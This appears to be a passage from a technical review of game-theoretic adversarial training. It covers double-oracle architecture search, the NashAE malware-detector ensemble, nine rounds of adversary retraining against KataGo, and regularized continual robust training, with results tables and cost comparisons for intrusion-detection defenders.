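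Aung, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models*, bring the method back to image classification. In each round, their program searches for a new classifier design, trains it against the attacker's mix of attacks, and uses a linear program to solve the game between the stored classifiers and attacks. They report better robustness to FGSM and PGD than the original designs, though the double oracle method is meant for attacks the defender doesn't yet know.

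To save memory, they remove a strategy when another does at least as well against everything on the opposing list. This can be a mistake if the opposing list later grows. In the example, C beats A and B against both D1 and D2, so the defender could drop A and B before training D3. With only C left, D3 would appear to have a worst case of 10%, although A and B each evade it 35% of the time. A later attack search might rediscover them, but the defender would have to repeat the search. Keeping old attacks on disk and testing each new detector against them is safer, even if training no longer uses them.

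### NashAE: new weights for a fixed set of attacks

NashAE applies the game to malware traffic but does not search for new attacks. *A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector Against Powerful Adversaries* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines four detectors: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a small neural network. The attacker adjusts the weights on a fixed set of attacks to raise their success rate, and the defender adjusts the weights on the detectors to lower it.

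Both sides use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose which weights to try next. The attacks estimate gradients by sampling because a decision tree has no gradients. A repair step keeps the altered features within the rules for valid traffic.

Zhuang and colleagues compared NashAE with two other robust ensembles, Omni and NashRL, on the CTU-13 and Datacon2020-EMT datasets. The table gives approximate detection rates in percent when the attacker adapts the weights.

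| Dataset | Omni | NashRL | NashAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | 22 | about 80 | about 80 |
| Datacon2020-EMT | not stated | below 60 | about 75 |

The headline gain of 58 points matches NashAE's lead over Omni on CTU-13. NashRL, which also uses a game, trails NashAE by only 2.5 points on that dataset but by more than 15 on the other. NashAE converged after about 15 iterations.

The attacker's half of this search may be unnecessary. In the stated objective, the attack's success is a weighted average over the individual attacks, so no mix can beat the strongest single attack against fixed detectors. The program could find that attack by testing each one once. Searching makes more sense for the detector weights, because a combined detector's decision isn't a simple average of its members' results. Zhuang and colleagues don't name the attacks in their pool, so it is hard to judge how much the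 pool covers. Their method corresponds to step 1 of the double oracle method, so it would not find attack C however well the program chose the weights.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining in Go

The most thorough test of repeated retraining comes from the board game Go. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues published a weakness in KataGo, a freely available program that plays far better than any human. They trained an adversary that gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the ring. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against a strong 2022 version of KataGo, although the adversary loses to human amateurs.

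*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, started a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions that the cyclic attack produces. The second alternated between training a new adversary and retraining KataGo, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patterns, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

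Newly trained adversaries then attacked each defence. They could query the defended network but couldn't see its parameters. The table gives KataGo's search effort in visits, the number of positions it examines per move. KataGo plays above human level from about 64 visits. The last column gives the computation used to produce the adversary, including earlier versions it started from, as a percentage of the computation used to produce the defended program.

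| Defence | New adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins (%) | Relative training cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Non-cyclic "gift" attack | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81 | 5 |
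| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

The practice positions did stop the attacks they came from. After the developer added positions from the first two adversaries in the table, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the cyclic one's fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096. But a new cyclic adversary then took only 293 GPU-days of further training to beat the updated program. (A GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100.)

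In each of the nine rounds, the new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it also beat the earlier ones. The next adversary then usually found another variation of the ring. A human who has learned to counter one of these variations can counter nearly all of them, but KataGo had to learn to counter each one almost from scratch.

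Retraining did make the program harder to attack when it searched deeply. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and a second one dropped from 91% to 5%. But the ninth adversary still won 59% at 4,096 visits, so the other adversaries' low win rates were partly due to failures in their training.

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as many as the 282 used to retrain KataGo. Of those 5,114, 1,005 went to the ninth adversary, which no version of KataGo trained against. Excluding that adversary, the defence project took about 4,391 GPU-days, 94% of them for attacks. The separately trained adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, roughly a third of that total, and needed no access to the intermediate versions.

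This only partly tested the double oracle method, because in each round KataGo faced one frozen adversary in 18% of its new games and played itself in the rest, and the final defender was a single network rather than a mix of all nine. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO and faster ways to generate varied attacks as possible improvements. They also cite concurrent work in which a hybrid of the two network types handled a set of cyclic positions better but remained vulnerable.

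An intruder can rarely practice without limit against an exact copy of the defender, as the Go adversaries did. But Go has fixed rules and few legal moves, so the set of possible attacks is much easier to define than for network traffic.

### Keeping old defences while learning new ones

KataGo kept its resistance to old adversaries. Its window of recent training games was large enough to include games from every previous round, which Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned but think probably helped.

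*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* compares updates with and without such reminders. A CIFAR-10 classifier first trains on $\ell_2$ attacks, then three more are introduced at intervals: StAdv, $\ell_\infty$ and ReColor, which shifts an image's colours. When the update used only the newest attack, accuracy under StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.2% as soon as the model trained on $\ell_\infty$.

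The proposed remedy penalises the distance that an attack can move the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. The reason is a bound on how much the losses under two attacks can differ:

$$L_1-L_2\;\le\;M(d_1+d_2)+D.$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the largest distances that each attack can move the logits, on average, $M$ bounds how quickly the loss changes with the logits, and $D$ is a sampling error that shrinks with more data. If neither attack can move the logits far, a model that resists one should also resist the other. But the defender can only measure and reduce the distance for known attacks, so an unknown attack may still have a large $d_2$.

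The penalty helped even before the defender knew about the later attacks. After training on $\ell_2$ alone, union accuracy over all four attacks was 31.3% with the penalty and 1.2% without it. The table shows results after the last update, and the total hours include the initial training and all three updates.

| Training method | Union accuracy (%) | Hours for last update | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
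| Newest attack only | 2.5 | 3.1 | 16.1 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 19.2 | 4.2 | 27.9 |
| One known attack per batch | 29.4 | 2.3 | 15.7 |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 34.9 | 3.4 | 26.9 |
| Max rule over known attacks | 36.0 | 8.5 | 26.8 |
| Max rule, one training run from scratch | 37.4 | – | 61.1 |

The sampling method draws one known attack per batch, favouring those with high error rates, as E-AT does. Returning to old attacks did more to prevent forgetting than the penalty did, and using both worked better than either alone. Updating with the max rule and no penalty produced a slightly more robust final model than sampling with the penalty, in the same total time. However, its updates took longer as the list grew, from 4.0 hours with two attacks to 8.5 with four, while those with sampling and the penalty stayed near three hours. It also gave less protection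 against attacks the model hadn't yet seen. After the first update, accuracy was 49.0% under ReColor and 12.5% under $\ell_\infty$, compared with 63.3% and 15.4% for sampling with the penalty.

Speed matters because attackers can exploit a weakness until the update is finished. The paper's problem definition therefore includes a grace period, during which the defender accepts a higher loss while adapting to a new attack. For an intrusion detector, that period also has to cover discovering the attack, collecting labelled traffic and checking for false alarms. Training from scratch gave better results than short updates on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, so a defender might use short updates between occasional full retraining runs.

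### Rising costs and when to stop

Each round of the double oracle method takes more computation than the last. Testing $n$ detectors against $n$ attacks takes $n^2$ measurements, or 2,500 after 50 rounds. These measurements take little computation compared with the searches, since each attack step against a mix of ten detectors may need a gradient from all ten. A deployed system that draws one detector per flow runs only that detector, but it has to keep all of them in memory.

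A defender can reasonably stop adding attacks when a new one barely beats the current mix. With 1,000 test flows and an evasion rate near 30%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a two-point improvement may be chance. For example, the rule could be to stop once several different searches, including one that doesn't use gradients, all fail to find an attack that beats the mix by at least five points.

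The Go experiments show how such a rule can fail. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, and a defender who stopped there might have thought the program was secure. The ninth adversary then beat all of those versions, even with deep search. The original cyclic adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. A search that has levelled off may therefore be close to a breakthrough, possibly without any sign of it in the training curve.

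Defenders will often have to stop because their budget has run out, so they have to decide how to divide it. If defending against a known attack takes as few resources as it did in Go, most of the budget should go to finding attacks that differ from those already in the pool. Another variation on padding may improve the pool less than a first attempt at splitting transfers, even if the padding variation evades the current detector more often.
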